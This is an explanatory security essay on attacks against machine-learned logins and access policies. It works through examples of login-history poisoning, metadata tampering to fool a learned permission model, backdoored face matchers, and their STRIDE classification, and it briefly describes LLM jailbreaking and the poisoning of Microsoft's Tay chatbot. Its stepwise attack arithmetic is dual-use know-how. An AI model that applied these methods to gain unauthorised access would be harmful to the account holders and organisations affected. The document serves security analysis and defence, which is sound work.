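Suppose Ben's region accounts for 2% of all logins and 0.1% of Carla's. The ratio is 0.02/0.001, or 20, which counts heavily against him. If accepted logins later raise the region's share of Carla's history to 10%, the ratio falls to 0.02/0.1, or 0.2, which counts in his favour.

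If Carla has 1,000 logins on record, one of them from that region, Ben needs 110 accepted logins to raise the region's share to 10%. Twenty are enough to bring the ratio just below 1. If the service keeps only her latest 100 logins, he needs only ten to reach 10%.

Ben has to get these logins accepted while his region still looks suspicious, but other features can offset it. The service treats the features as independent and multiplies their ratios. If Ben uses the same browser as Carla, and it accounts for 5% of all logins and 80% of hers, its ratio is 0.0625. Multiplying this by the region's ratio of 20 gives 1.25.

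Suppose the program asks for a phone code when the total is above 2 for an ordinary login, or above 0.5 for changing bank details. With Carla's password, Ben can log in but can't change her bank details. After two accepted logins, his region accounts for 3 of her 1,002 logins and the total falls to about 0.42, so he can change her bank details without a code.

The service could add a login to Carla's history only if she has also entered a phone code. This works like requiring a PIN before updating a face template, and has a similar drawback. If Carla moves to another city, she'll have to enter codes until the service has learned her new pattern.

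That precaution does not help if Ben already knows Carla's pattern. Suppose a leaked login record shows where she usually logs in and which browser she uses. Her region accounts for 2% of all logins and 90% of hers, so its ratio is about 0.022. Ben can route his connection through an address in that region and make his browser report the same details as hers. His first attempt then gets a low score without any poisoning. He also leaves less evidence, because Carla's history shows no series of logins from a strange place.

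A private key stored on Carla's device would be harder to fake than a description of the device. Singh and colleagues' design uses such a key to protect access tokens, the passes that a program presents after login. A thief who copies a token cannot use it without the matching key. A service could recognise devices in the same way, and a leaked list of browsers and locations would not contain the keys.

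### Learning permissions from past decisions

Most organisations use human-written rules to decide what users may do. *Machine Learning in Access Control* (Nobi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes the main types. An access control list names the users who may open each file. Role-based access control gives rights to roles, such as clerk, and assigns people to them. Attribute-based access control uses rules about users and resources, such as a rule that only the sales manager may open the sales department's files.

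Deep-learning-based access control replaces these rules with a neural network. Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control*, trained networks on records of who was allowed to do what. Each record describes a user and a resource and ends with a 1 or a 0 for each operation. In a record ending in 1101, the user may perform the first, second and fourth operations but not the third.

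The descriptions are metadata, information the organisation already holds for other purposes. Under a written policy, an administrator might combine a customer's joining date, spending and credit history into a status such as "platinum", then write a rule for platinum customers. The network can use these details directly, without the combined status.

When a user requests an operation, the program looks up the metadata for the user and the resource and converts it into binary digits. The network outputs a probability for each operation, and the program compares the requested operation's probability with a threshold of 0.5 to decide whether to grant the request.

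Nobi and colleagues tested three network designs on two datasets from Amazon and eight artificial ones. They generated the artificial permissions from rules, and in several datasets they hid some of the metadata from the networks to make the task more realistic. They trained the networks on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

| Method | Permitted requests granted | Forbidden requests granted |
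|---|---|---|
| XuStoller, which extracts written rules from past permissions | 0% to 25% | Very few |
| Rhapsody, which also extracts rules | 20% to 85% | Very few |
| EPDE-ML, which combines many decision trees | Below 90% on average | 6% to 23% on the artificial datasets |
| Deep networks | Above 95% on most balanced datasets | Below 5% on most balanced datasets |

These results are good evidence that a network can handle requests that extracted rules do not cover. The rule-based methods granted few forbidden requests, but they refused many that they should have allowed. But most of the datasets were artificial, and the networks had no apparent advantage on Amazon's data. Nobi and colleagues say the Amazon data covers only a small part of the company and does not reflect its full complexity.

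### Over-provision

Over-provision means giving users access that they should not have. A model with a false positive rate of 5% grants one in 20 forbidden requests. If 200 operations are forbidden to Ben, he could find about ten that the model allows by requesting all 200 under his own name. This estimate is rough because the test requests may not resemble Ben's. Still, a 5% rate is a much weaker standard than the one in 50,000 that Android sets for false acceptance by a face or fingerprint system.

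The measured rate can also miss some over-provision. Nobi and colleagues note that administrators often save work by giving people too much access. A network trained on the administrators' decisions may learn to do the same, and a test against those decisions would count the excess access as correct.

Unbalanced records create another problem. About 93% of the decisions in the larger Amazon dataset are grants, so a program that granted every request would be right 93% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its grants that are correct with the share of permitted requests that it grants, would be about 0.96 out of 1. But it would also grant every request that should be denied, giving it a false positive rate of 100%. This helps explain why the deep networks had good F1 scores and a high false positive rate on that dataset.

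A 2025 review by Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues, which has the same main title as the 2022 survey, gives an accuracy of 92.6% for EPDE-ML on Amazon's data, while Cappelletti and colleagues reached only around 50% with several methods. How researchers prepare and balance the data may explain much of the difference, so a single accuracy figure is weak evidence of safety.

An organisation can reduce over-provision by raising the threshold. Suppose a wrong grant costs *C* times as much as a wrong refusal, and the model gives probability *p* that a request is legitimate. The expected cost of granting it is (1 − p)C, and that of refusing it is *p*. Granting is cheaper only when

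p > C/(C + 1)

If wrongly granting access is as harmful as wrongly refusing it, the threshold for granting access should be 0.5, the value Nobi and colleagues used. If a wrong grant is 99 times as harmful, the threshold should be 0.99. This assumes that the probabilities are accurate, but a network can assign a high probability to the wrong decision for a user unlike any in its training data. Raising the threshold also means refusing more people who need access.

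### Altering the user's record

If the network relies on metadata, Ben can try to change his own. Suppose a simplified model adds up points and grants access to salary records when the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is above 0.5, where *z* is the total. Everyone starts at −3. Senior staff get 3 points, members of the finance department 1.5, people at head office 1 and people on the audit project 0.8.

Ben is a junior clerk in finance, so his total is −1.5 and his probability is 18%. If he changes his office to head office in the staff directory, the probability rises to 38%. If he then adds himself to the audit project's member list, it rises to 57% and the model grants access. Neither change would have given him access under a written rule that only senior staff may see the records.

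This is similar to the earlier attack in which Ben changed his role from "clerk" to "administrator" in a cookie. A programmer can easily see that a role field affects security, but nobody may have thought to protect the office field, because it was only there to help colleagues find one another.

Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu tested this kind of attack in 2022. According to the 2025 review, they altered information about users and resources in a simulated system that used ResNet, a common type of deep network. Small changes could make the model wrongly grant access, although constraints specific to access control prevented some attacks. A constraint could, for instance, specify which fields a user can change. In the example above, the attack would fail if only the personnel department could edit a person's office.

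The review gives no success rates for these attacks and is inconsistent about whether the attacker had access to the model. Access makes the attack much more practical because the attacker can test changes privately. Without it, they may have to submit suspicious requests to the real system. The experiment therefore shows that the attack is possible, but not how often a real employee could carry it out.

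An attacker may also gain access by hiding information. Suppose most records without a contract end date belong to permanent staff, who have more rights than contractors. A contractor who deletes the end date from his record might then get a permanent employee's access.

### Poisoning the decisions

Ben could also try to influence the decisions that the model learns from. Suppose clerks have asked to open a salary file 40 times and managers have agreed four times. A model that considered only the job and the file would estimate a 10% chance that a clerk's request was legitimate. If Ben persuades a careless manager to approve 33 more requests, managers will have granted 37 of 73, or 51%. After retraining, the model grants access to every clerk, including those no manager approved. By contrast, a mistaken entry in an access control list affects only the person it names.

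There is little direct evidence for this attack. The 2025 review, which covers research up to the end of 2024, found only one study of attacks against learned access control, the 2022 experiment, which changed the model's inputs and not its training records. *WAPP* (2026) studies poisoning in a related system, a web firewall that learns from live traffic which requests to allow. It measures how far malicious traffic contaminates the list of allowed requests and how many attacks then get through. It also tests a defence that removes untrusted traffic before learning. The results concern requests to a website, so they cannot provide a success rate for poisoning employees' permissions.

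An organisation that discovers bad records can remove them and retrain the model from scratch. Machine unlearning is meant to achieve the same effect with less work. Martínez Llamas, Preuveneers and Joosen (2025), in *Certified unlearning for a trustworthy machine learning-based access control administration*, tested it on real-world access data and reported that it could effectively reverse old policies and correct faults in the model.

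*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) is much less favourable, finding more generally that current unlearning methods offer limited benefit over retraining. Both results can hold if the success of unlearning depends on the method and on what it has to remove. Reversing a known policy change is easier in one important respect, because the organisation knows which records to remove, whereas in the salary example it would first have to discover that the 33 approvals were improper.

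### The case for learned policies

Nobi and colleagues argue for learned policies because good ones are hard to write by hand. Administrators must choose meaningful attributes, write rules for them and keep the rules current as people and systems change. In practice, some users have more access than they should, and others lack access they need. Cloud services and connected devices add to the work because programs also request access from one another.

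Their 2022 survey adds that role-based systems can suffer from "role explosion", in which an organisation creates so many roles that permissions begin to leak. Attribute-based rules are more flexible but require a skilled administrator. In very large systems, listing every necessary rule may be impossible.

This is a strong argument against assuming that a written policy is safe just because people can read it. If administrators routinely give everyone too much access, a model that wrongly grants some access might still be an improvement. Showing this would require comparing the model's grants and the administrators' grants with a carefully checked record of what each employee needs. Past permissions are not an adequate test, because they may contain the mistakes that the model is meant to correct.

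### The difficulty of checking a learned policy

Nobi and colleagues also make the main case against learned policies. In their 2025 review, they warn that testing a model on new examples cannot find every wrong decision, and that unauthorized access can do more harm than a wrongful refusal. They say that traditional policies have established verification methods, while learned ones still need a systematic framework. Cappelletti and colleagues likewise questioned whether anyone can explain or verify the decisions of black-box models.

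The Amazon data contains too few refusals for a test to establish a very low false positive rate. A fifth of the larger dataset is about 6,550 records, of which only about 460 are refusals. Even if a model granted none of those 460 requests, its true false positive rate could be as high as 0.65% at the 95% confidence level. To show a rate below one in 100,000 with the same confidence, an organisation would need to test the model on about 300,000 forbidden requests without it granting any.

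An organisation can check some rules against every decision the model would make. With 4,500 users, 4,500 resources and four operations, there are 81 million decisions, few enough for a computer to calculate. The organisation could confirm, for example, that the model lets no clerk create accounts. But someone has to write each rule first, and covering everything that matters would take many rules. The result also holds only until someone's metadata changes. If 16 metadata fields can each take ten values, there are 10¹⁶ combinations, and checking them all at a million a second would take more than 300 years.

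Explanations of individual decisions are of limited help. Nobi and colleagues proposed two ways to explain why their network granted or refused a request, but say that neither is completely accurate. An administrator could therefore approve a decision because of a plausible explanation that leaves out the real cause.

Permissions are also harder to update in a neural network. An administrator can revoke one of Ben's rights in an access control list by deleting a line, but changing a network's answer about him requires adjusting weights that also affect its answers about other people. The review reports that updated models may fail to learn a change fully or may forget existing permissions. The organisation would therefore have to test other users' access as well as Ben's after each update.

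Some designs use a model alongside the written policy. Martínez Llamas and colleagues describe machine learning as a complement to written rules, because it can detect unusual requests. If access requires approval from both the rules and the model, a mistaken approval by the model cannot give Ben a right that the rules deny him. The organisation still has to write and maintain the rules, so it loses much of the benefit that Nobi and colleagues hoped for.

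A model can also help people maintain a written policy. The 2025 review describes P-DIFF, which uses access logs to spot changes in a policy and help administrators trace the cause of an intrusion. On data from five real systems, including Wikipedia, it detected 86% to 100% of policy changes, and 89% of its alerts were correct. If P-DIFF misses a change, an administrator may overlook a mistake in the policy, but P-DIFF does not grant access itself.

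## Whether these attacks are privilege escalation in the traditional sense

If a learned policy wrongly lets Ben create accounts under his own name, most people would call that privilege escalation. It is less obvious what to call it when a face matcher admits him as Carla, because every later permission check gives the right answer for Carla's account. The argument that he has still elevated his privileges has three premises:

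1. Elevation of privilege means exercising rights that the access policy does not give you.
2. A face login enforces the policy through its acceptance region, the set of samples that it accepts as a particular user's.
3. Leaked data or poisoning puts the attacker inside that region.

If all three are true, Ben has elevated his privileges even though the payroll program skipped no permission check.

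### Rights that the policy does not give

The first premise uses the broad definition of elevation, which not everyone who applies STRIDE shares. *Systemic Risk and Vulnerability Analysis of Multi-cloud Environments* (2023) uses it, but *5G System Security Analysis* (2021) keeps Microsoft's narrower wording, which requires privileged access. Singh and colleagues describe an attacker who is, or has become, a trusted insider with enough privilege to destroy the system. A payroll administrator might not have that much privilege.

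*A Survey on Threat Situation Awareness Systems* (2021) counts exploiting a vulnerability to gain an ordinary user's permissions as privilege escalation. But it describes someone who steals a user's credentials as having only "initial access", with escalation still to come. So Ben would escalate his privileges if he got into Ana's account through a backdoor, which resembles a vulnerability, but not if he used a stolen photograph, which resembles a stolen credential.

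Mauri and Damiani (2021), in *STRIDE-AI*, contradict the premise most directly. They describe elevation as similar to spoofing, except that the attacker raises his own security level to an administrator's instead of taking on someone else's identity. By that definition, an attack in which the model mistakes Ben for Carla is not elevation. The disagreement is about what "elevation" means, so no experiment can settle it.

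### The acceptance region and the policy

A face matcher helps enforce the company's policy on rights, although one could object to the second premise on the grounds that the matcher only identifies people. The policy is about Carla herself, but the program handles only a session with her name on it. The acceptance region connects the two by determining which faces are accepted as hers. If it expands to include Ben's face, the company in effect lets both of them create accounts, although nobody has edited the permissions.

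But the region can't be the policy itself. If the policy were to admit whoever the model accepts, everyone inside the region would be authorized, and no attack on the model could count as elevation of privilege.

The policy doesn't have to be written down. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition of vulnerability that covers violations of "an explicit or implicit security policy". The company may never have written that only Carla is allowed to open her account, but everyone who uses the login relies on that rule. By choosing a false acceptance rate (FAR) of one in 100,000, the company accepted a small risk of admitting a stranger, but it did not give any stranger permission.

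The policy is harder to separate from the model when a network has replaced the written access rules. Suppose the network lets Ben open a salary file. To show that he has exceeded the policy, we have to establish what the policy was, perhaps by asking what his managers would have decided. If they disagree or have never considered the question, there may be no answer.

### Getting inside the region

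The third premise covers several different changes to the decision rule

d(f(x), t) < τ

A stolen or rebuilt face changes the sample *x* but does not move Carla's region. Poisoned training data changes the network *f*, which then maps a face with the trigger to a different place. Template poisoning changes *t*, which moves the region towards the attacker.

Some software errors do not fit the premise. In the earlier example of a distance that is "not a number", the program admits Ben even though he is outside the acceptance region. This does not weaken the case for elevation, but the attack is an authentication bypass that does not depend on the region.

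The premise is also true only when an attack succeeds. Membership inference does not change any of the quantities in the rule. In Le Roux and colleagues' tests, a trigger meant to match everyone usually failed to get the attacker access.

The account holder's consent doesn't affect whether an attack is privilege escalation. If Ana enrols with a patch so that Ben can use her account, Ben still has rights that the company did not give him, and Ana can't grant them because she doesn't set the company's policy.

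### The objection that this is spoofing

The main objection is that, even if all three premises are true, Ben is acting with Carla's rights and his own account has gained none. STRIDE already has a category for this, spoofing, and calling the attack elevation of privilege may lead a designer to look for a fault in permission checks that worked.

*Frictionless Authentication System* (2018) sorts threats the way this objection recommends. It applies STRIDE to a system that calculates an authentication score from sensor data collected by a person's devices. It classifies unauthorized access to a service as spoofing, with careful registration and strong mutual authentication as the remedies, and changing the score as tampering. It lists elevation of privilege as a separate threat, in which the attacker seeks elevated access to the service's resources, and the remedy is to give each user as few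 rights as possible.

The objection is correct that Ben used spoofing. But he can now create accounts, which the company does not allow him to do, so he has also elevated his privileges in the broad sense. The objection refutes only the stronger claim that the attack is elevation instead of spoofing.

The hard case is an attacker whose own undisguised face the system accepts as someone else's. This can happen by chance, after a template has drifted, or after someone has planted a new one. If Ben types Carla's name and then shows his own face, he is making a false claim. At a door with a one-to-many camera, he only shows his face, without claiming to be anyone. The system matches him to Carla, and he may not know whose rights he is using.

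If Ben planted his template in Carla's record, "tampering" describes his method better than "spoofing", because he deceives the system by altering its database. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* lists a similar threat to Husky AI, a demonstration program that recognises photographs of huskies. In this ordinary server attack, an attacker adds his own key to the list of keys that can open an account on the server. The post classifies this as tampering and elevation of privilege, not spoofing. A planted template works the same way. Ben authenticates with his own face, and the altered record connects it to Carla's account.

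A chance match is different because Ben has altered nothing. An honest employee could open Carla's account this way without noticing, and by the first premise he would have elevated his privileges as soon as he used one of her rights. That is an odd way to describe an accident, although the company would have the same fault to fix.

### Microsoft's list of failures

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O’Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 kinds of deliberate attack and indicates for each whether the attacker violates the "traditional technological notion of access/authorization".

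| Answer | Attacks |
|---|---|
| No | Perturbation, poisoning, model inversion, membership inference, model stealing, reprogramming, adversarial objects in the physical world |
| Yes | A malicious provider recovering training data, attacks on the supply chain, a backdoor planted by a provider, exploiting faults in supporting software |

Perturbation means altering an input to change the model's answer. Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that this requires no special privileges, because the attacker prepares the altered image privately and submits it as a legitimate user would. Their example of poisoning is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. An attacker only had to be a Twitter user to corrupt it. The physical attacks they mark "No" include eyewear that fools face recognition, much like the glasses in the template-poisoning experiments.

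The same reasoning would imply that logging in with a stolen password does not violate access control, which hardly anyone would accept. Ben needs no special privileges to reach the payroll login page, and he submits Carla's password just as she would. Siva Kumar and colleagues consider how the input reaches the model, but with a login it also matters what access the model's answer grants. Their approach makes more sense for one of their other examples, in which noise makes a normal X-ray look abnormal. The wrong diagnosis could do serious harm, but it gives the attacker no new rights.

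They are tentative about the "No" answers, writing that "it feels like" the attacker is not misusing the system. They are also unsure about the "Yes" answers. A provider who plants a backdoor is misusing trusted access, but they say the legal position may depend on the provider's contract with the customer. They give a similar reason for attacks on supporting software, although the adversary in their example submits a corrupt file and need not be trusted by anyone.

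The same backdoor can also get different answers on the list. Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack would be a "No" because it needed only poisoned training data, but the same trigger planted by a malicious provider would be a "Yes", even though Carla's account would be equally exposed in both cases.

### Shostack's reply

Shostack responded two months later in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He called the column of answers "a poster child for why diagrams are so helpful". When he sketched the X-ray system, he found that an attacker could not put an altered image back without permission to write to the store of clinical images, so the attacker did need a special privilege. He added that altering the image is tampering, which is already a traditional kind of misuse.

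His point about privilege depends on the design he drew. If patients uploaded their own X-rays, an attacker could submit an altered one without any special permission. But this supports his more general point that nobody can say which privileges an attack requires without showing where the attacker is in the system.

A diagram of the payroll login would have several such places. Anyone can stand in front of the camera, so Ben needs no privilege to show it a photograph or wear coloured glasses, and Siva Kumar and colleagues' "No" is correct for those attacks. To inject a video, he must control the device or software that supplies the picture. To poison the training set, he needs permission to add images or influence over someone who has it. To replace a template on a PC without Enhanced Sign-in Security, he must be its administrator. He would then be using one privilege to gain another, which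 is close to what most people mean by escalation.

Shostack did not expect a STRIDE review to find perturbation attacks unless the analysts had special training. He also left open whether to treat attacks on models as subsets of the STRIDE categories or to create a new set of categories.

### STRIDE rewritten for machine learning

Mauri and Damiani adapted STRIDE for machine learning. Their method starts with a list of what a project uses and produces, from raw data to the finished model's answers. For each item, an analyst works out how it could fail, which security property the failure would violate, and which STRIDE threat matches that property. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) extended the method from data to models. The table shows the items most relevant to a login.

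| Item | Threats listed | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Spoofing, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation | 2021 |
| Labelled training data, including data with backdoors | Spoofing, tampering | 2021 |
| The model's answers | Spoofing, tampering, denial of service, elevation | 2021 |
| Trained model, including a poisoned one | Tampering, denial of service | 2022 |
| Deployed model | All six | 2022 |

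The two rows where a backdoor would appear before release do not include elevation because of how the properties are defined. Authorization, the property that elevation violates, means that only authorized parties can present inputs to the model and receive its outputs. Authenticity means that an output verifiably came from the model.

The payroll login can meet all three of these definitions even after Ben has poisoned it with pictures of purple sunglasses. A login camera has to accept input from anyone who wants to log in, so Ben is allowed to present his face. The answer "Carla" verifiably came from the model. Mauri and Damiani define integrity as protection against changes by unauthorized third parties, so on a literal reading integrity is also intact if Ben's job allowed him to add training pictures. Yet Ben can now create accounts, which the definitions don't address because they cover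 who may use the model but not what its answers let people do.

This gap matters more in a login system, which grants access based on the model's output, than in Mauri and Damiani's own example, a system that predicts equipment failures for a solar energy company. A wrong prediction there might waste an engineer's time, but it would not give anyone access.

The 2022 table allows for elevation through a deployed model, but it lists all six threats there, so it doesn't help an analyst tell one attack from another. A better definition of authorization for a login would add that the model's answer must not give anyone a right that the policy withholds. Poisoned training data would then count as a route to elevation in the payroll program but not at the solar company.

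Embrace The Red's list for Husky AI has a similar pattern. An altered model file counts as tampering, spoofing, denial of service and repudiation, but not elevation. A buffer overflow in the image-processing software counts as elevation because it could give the attacker control of the machine. This classification is reasonable for a program that only recognises huskies. The author had trouble placing attacks that use altered images, calling them spoofing in the main text and tampering in the appendix.

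### Categories in 2026

Recent analyses still disagree on whether these attacks are privilege escalation. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies STRIDE to a pedestrian-detection system for self-driving cars. It classifies poisoned images and backdoored pre-trained models under spoofing and tampering. Elevation of privilege means that an attacker gains greater access to the processes that extract features or run the model, and can then change the algorithms or steal data. In this analysis, elevated access leads to a manipulated model, but in a login system a manipulated model can also give the attacker access.

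*STRIDE-AI* (2026), a separate framework with the same name as Mauri and Damiani's, describes elevation in AI as jailbreaking rather than gaining root access (full control of a machine). Jailbreaking means getting a language model to do something its developers told it to refuse. A face matcher has no such instructions to override, so the description does not transfer directly. Under this description, though, someone can elevate their privileges by changing how a model behaves, without defeating a conventional permission check. The premise argument also depends on accepting this.

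*Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (2026) says that STRIDE has difficulty identifying the risks of machine learning because the technology has only recently come into practical use. This criticism, like Shostack's, is about finding threats. It does not address how an analyst should classify a backdoor once it has been found.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a downloaded model file, which runs when someone loads the file and compromises the host computer, from a backdoor, which compromises only the model's behaviour. One file could contain both. Security reviewers traditionally look for the first, but in a learned authenticator the second can be just as serious, because the model's behaviour determines who gets in.

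Other catalogues sort attacks in ways that don't require a choice between spoofing and elevation. Mauri and Damiani described MITRE ATLAS in 2022 as a collection of attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems, based on demonstrations, real incidents and research. ATLAS can list poisoning as a technique regardless of what the attacker gains. An early NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, a 2019 draft, mostly combined academic surveys. Spring and colleagues complained that it did not reconcile its terms with NIST's own security glossary, so it could not be used to settle what "privilege" means when a model makes the decision. OWASP's 2021 example of elevation, acting as a user without being logged in, fits a fail-open error well but a fooled face matcher less well, because the program has logged Ben in as Carla.

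### Flaws in models and vulnerability databases

Security teams track flaws with two catalogues that MITRE runs. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives an identifier to a particular flaw in a particular product. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the types of mistake behind such flaws, including improper privilege management and failing open. A flaw needs a CVE identifier to enter the US National Vulnerability Database, and Spring and colleagues explain that when federal rules require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take this to mean the ones in that database.

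Spring and colleagues considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers, and concluded that the written rules already allowed it. Under those rules, a flaw must count as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one, should count if the organisation assigning identifiers finds that it violates the product's security policy, and may count if it merely has a negative impact. None of these rules requires anyone to decide whether the attack is spoofing or elevation of privilege.

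A flaw can be in a system's configuration, its code, a communication protocol or an underlying algorithm. The existing process for assigning vulnerability identifiers handles faulty code well, including faults in machine-learning libraries. A comparison that accepts "not a number" would be an ordinary code flaw, and the Samsung fingerprint fault received an identifier. A particular trained model is also fairly clearly a product, so a backdoored face matcher could receive one too.

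General weaknesses in learning algorithms are harder to handle because no single vendor can patch them. As of 2020, the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about vulnerabilities, had issued one note about such a weakness, warning that attackers could make classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method, give arbitrary wrong answers. The note had no CVE identifier. CWE had one entry for such attacks, CWE-1039, which covers recognition systems that handle altered inputs badly. Spring and colleagues matched it to the first of Siva Kumar and colleagues' 11 attacks and suggested that the other ten also needed entries.

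### Sorting the attacks

The table separates what the attacker does from what he gains. The third column gives the first security property to fail, though a different one often fails at the login.

| Attack | Method | First property violated | Resulting right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked photograph or template | Present the victim's face, or one rebuilt from the template | Confidentiality | The victim's rights |
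| Poisoned training data | Add samples that teach the model a trigger | Integrity of the training data | The rights of any account that the trigger matches |
| Template drift | Log in repeatedly in a disguise | Authentication, then integrity of the template | The victim's rights, eventually without the disguise |
| Template replacement | Write his own template into the victim's record | Integrity of the template store | The victim's rights |
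| Chance false acceptance | Present his own face | Authentication | The rights of the account it matches |
| Software error that fails open | Trigger the fault | Authentication, or availability if he first overloads a service | The rights of the account he claims |
| Learned policy, altered record | Change his own metadata | Integrity of the metadata | A new right under his own name |
| Learned policy, mistaken grant | Make an ordinary request | Authorization | A new right under his own name |

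If the victim posted the photograph publicly, nothing has leaked and authentication is the first property to fail.

In the first six rows, the attacker uses someone else's account, so the same backdoor can be horizontal escalation when its trigger matches Ana and vertical when it matches Carla. None of the six attacks counts as elevation under a definition limited to failed permission checks or accounts that gain new rights.

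The last two rows differ because Ben's own account gains the right. If that right is an administrator's, these cases fit even Mauri and Damiani's narrow description of elevation. But a mistaken grant counts as elevation only if someone can show that the policy withheld the right, and an organisation that replaced its written rules with the network may have no record to show this.

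## Limits on what one wrong acceptance can give

Once Ben is in Carla's account, he can do everything the payroll program lets her session do, whatever his entry is called. Any matcher a company buys will sometimes make mistakes, but the company can limit how many attempts Ben gets, what he needs besides an accepted face, and what the session can do once he is in.

### Attempts and searches

If a matcher accepts each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting in within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With five attempts, a random stranger gets in about 0.05% of the time at a false match rate of one in 10,000, while an attacker whose attempts each succeed half the time gets in about 97% of the time.

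Real attempts are seldom independent, because the same face or fake tends to get the same result. This hardly matters for the stranger, since five attempts can never give more than five times the chance of one, but it matters more for the attacker. If half of all attackers had a fake that always worked and the other half had one that never did, the average success rate would still be 50% per attempt, but retrying would help nobody. Half of them would still get in on the first attempt, so a limit on attempts does little against a good fake.

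Limits on failed attempts often reset when the owner logs in, so a stranger could make four attempts a day on Ana's account, or 1,460 in a year. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, and the attempts are again independent, the stranger has about a 14% chance of getting in at least once that year.

A one-to-many search compares a face with every enrolled person at once. If a door camera searches 10,000 enrolled people with a false match rate of 0.01% per comparison, it finds at least one false match for about 63% of strangers. To keep this figure at 1%, a company would need a rate of about one in a million per comparison. It could instead ask each visitor to show a badge first, so that the camera compares the face with only one template. A stranger with a stolen badge would then pass 0.01% of the time.

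### What the NIST guidelines require

SP 800-63B-4, the authentication volume of NIST's guidelines, was finalized in July 2025. It separates requirements for services from recommendations, and some of the protections against fakes are only recommended.

| Subject | Rule in SP 800-63B-4 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing | Use a biometric only together with a physical authenticator | Must |
| False matches | One in 10,000 or better for every demographic group | Must |
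| False non-matches | Below 5% | Should |
| Detection of fake samples | For faces | Must |
| Detection of fake samples | For fingerprints and irises | Should |
| Fakes accepted in testing | Below 7% | Should |
| Failures in a row before delays begin | Five, or ten with fake detection that meets the rules above | Must |
| Failures in a row before the biometric is disabled | 50, or 100 with fake detection | Must |
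| Place of comparison | On the user's device | Should |
| Alternative to the biometric | Always offer one | Must |

The demographic groups must include sex and skin tone where these affect performance, because the average can be good even when one group's rate is poor. NIST also requires one fixed threshold for everyone, so a vendor has to make it strict enough for the group with the most false matches, which may cause more false rejections in other groups.

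The required rate used to be one in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. The tenfold improvement applies only to strangers who don't try to deceive the system. The next table applies the attempt limits to two attackers, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
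|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 (a stranger) | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 7% (a fake at the recommended limit) | 30% | 52% | 99.9% |

After the first five or ten failures, each further attempt must wait at least 30 seconds. Someone with the device could still make all 100 attempts in about 45 minutes. Agencies may set stricter limits. Apple requires the passcode after five failures. At Apple's stated rate for Face ID, a random stranger has at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of being accepted within those five attempts, or 1 in 100,000 if the owner has enrolled a second appearance.

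A certificate may also be weaker evidence than a buyer expects. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops passkey standards, certifies biometric components at four levels. For Levels 1 and 2, *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) requires laboratories to test 25 subjects against a false acceptance rate limit of 1%, while the vendor itself must document a rate of 0.01%. The "plus" versions of both levels require 245 subjects and a laboratory result of 0.01%. If a product had a 1% rate, a stranger would have a 4.9% chance of being accepted at least once in five attempts. The real figure is probably lower, because the FIDO Alliance expects vendors to build well inside the limits to avoid failing the test by chance.

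The two organisations also use different units. NIST's rate is per comparison, while FIDO's is per transaction, which can include several captures before the system returns a decision. Anyone who multiplies a rate by a number of attempts has to count the attempts in the same unit as the rate.

The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has published criteria that outside assessors can now use to check services against the new text, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

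### A match on the phone and a signature from a key

Requiring a physical authenticator makes an attack harder for someone who will take any account. He could make five attempts on each of 10,000 accounts at a website that accepts a face alone. With a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000 attempts, he would open about five of the accounts. If each account also requires its owner's phone, he needs 10,000 phones to make the same attempts.

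Passkeys combine the phone and the face. When Carla registers with the payroll service, her phone creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it gives to the service. At each login:

1. The service sends the phone a random number that it has not used before.
2. The phone captures Carla's face and compares it with the template stored on the phone.
3. If they match, the phone signs the number with the private key.
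4. The service checks the signature with the public key.

The service never receives a face, an embedding or a score. The FIDO Alliance requires its authenticators to do matching on the device. NIST prefers local matching because an attack on a central matcher can affect many more people.

WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, also selects the key by the site's verified domain name, as NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* explains. If Ben lures Carla to a copy of the payroll site at another address, her phone will not produce a signature that the real site accepts.

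| Route to Carla's account | Effect of a passkey with matching on her phone |
|---|---|
| Templates leaked from the company | Closed, because the company stores none |
| Stolen photograph sent over the internet | Closed at login, because the attacker has no key |
| Scores or yes-or-no answers from a remote matcher | Closed, because the service does no matching |
| Stolen photograph shown to Carla's own phone | Open, subject to the liveness check and the attempt limit |
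| Backdoor in the phone's face network | Open to someone who has the phone |
| Altered template | Open to someone who can use the camera repeatedly or write to the template store |
| Carla's PIN | Open to someone who also has the phone |
| Mistaken grant by a learned access policy | Unaffected |

In ERNW's attack on Windows Hello for Business, the planted template led the PC to use the victim's genuine key, so the company's network had no basis for refusing the login. A valid signature proves that the device used the key but not whose face was in front of the camera, so the service has to rely on the device's face check.

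Malicious software on Carla's computer could also request a signature without her knowledge. NIST recommends authenticators that require a physical action, such as pressing a button. Carla's face is weak evidence that she meant to log in, because the front camera may capture it while she is doing something else. Where a service has to establish her intent, NIST's guidelines require an explicit step such as a tap.

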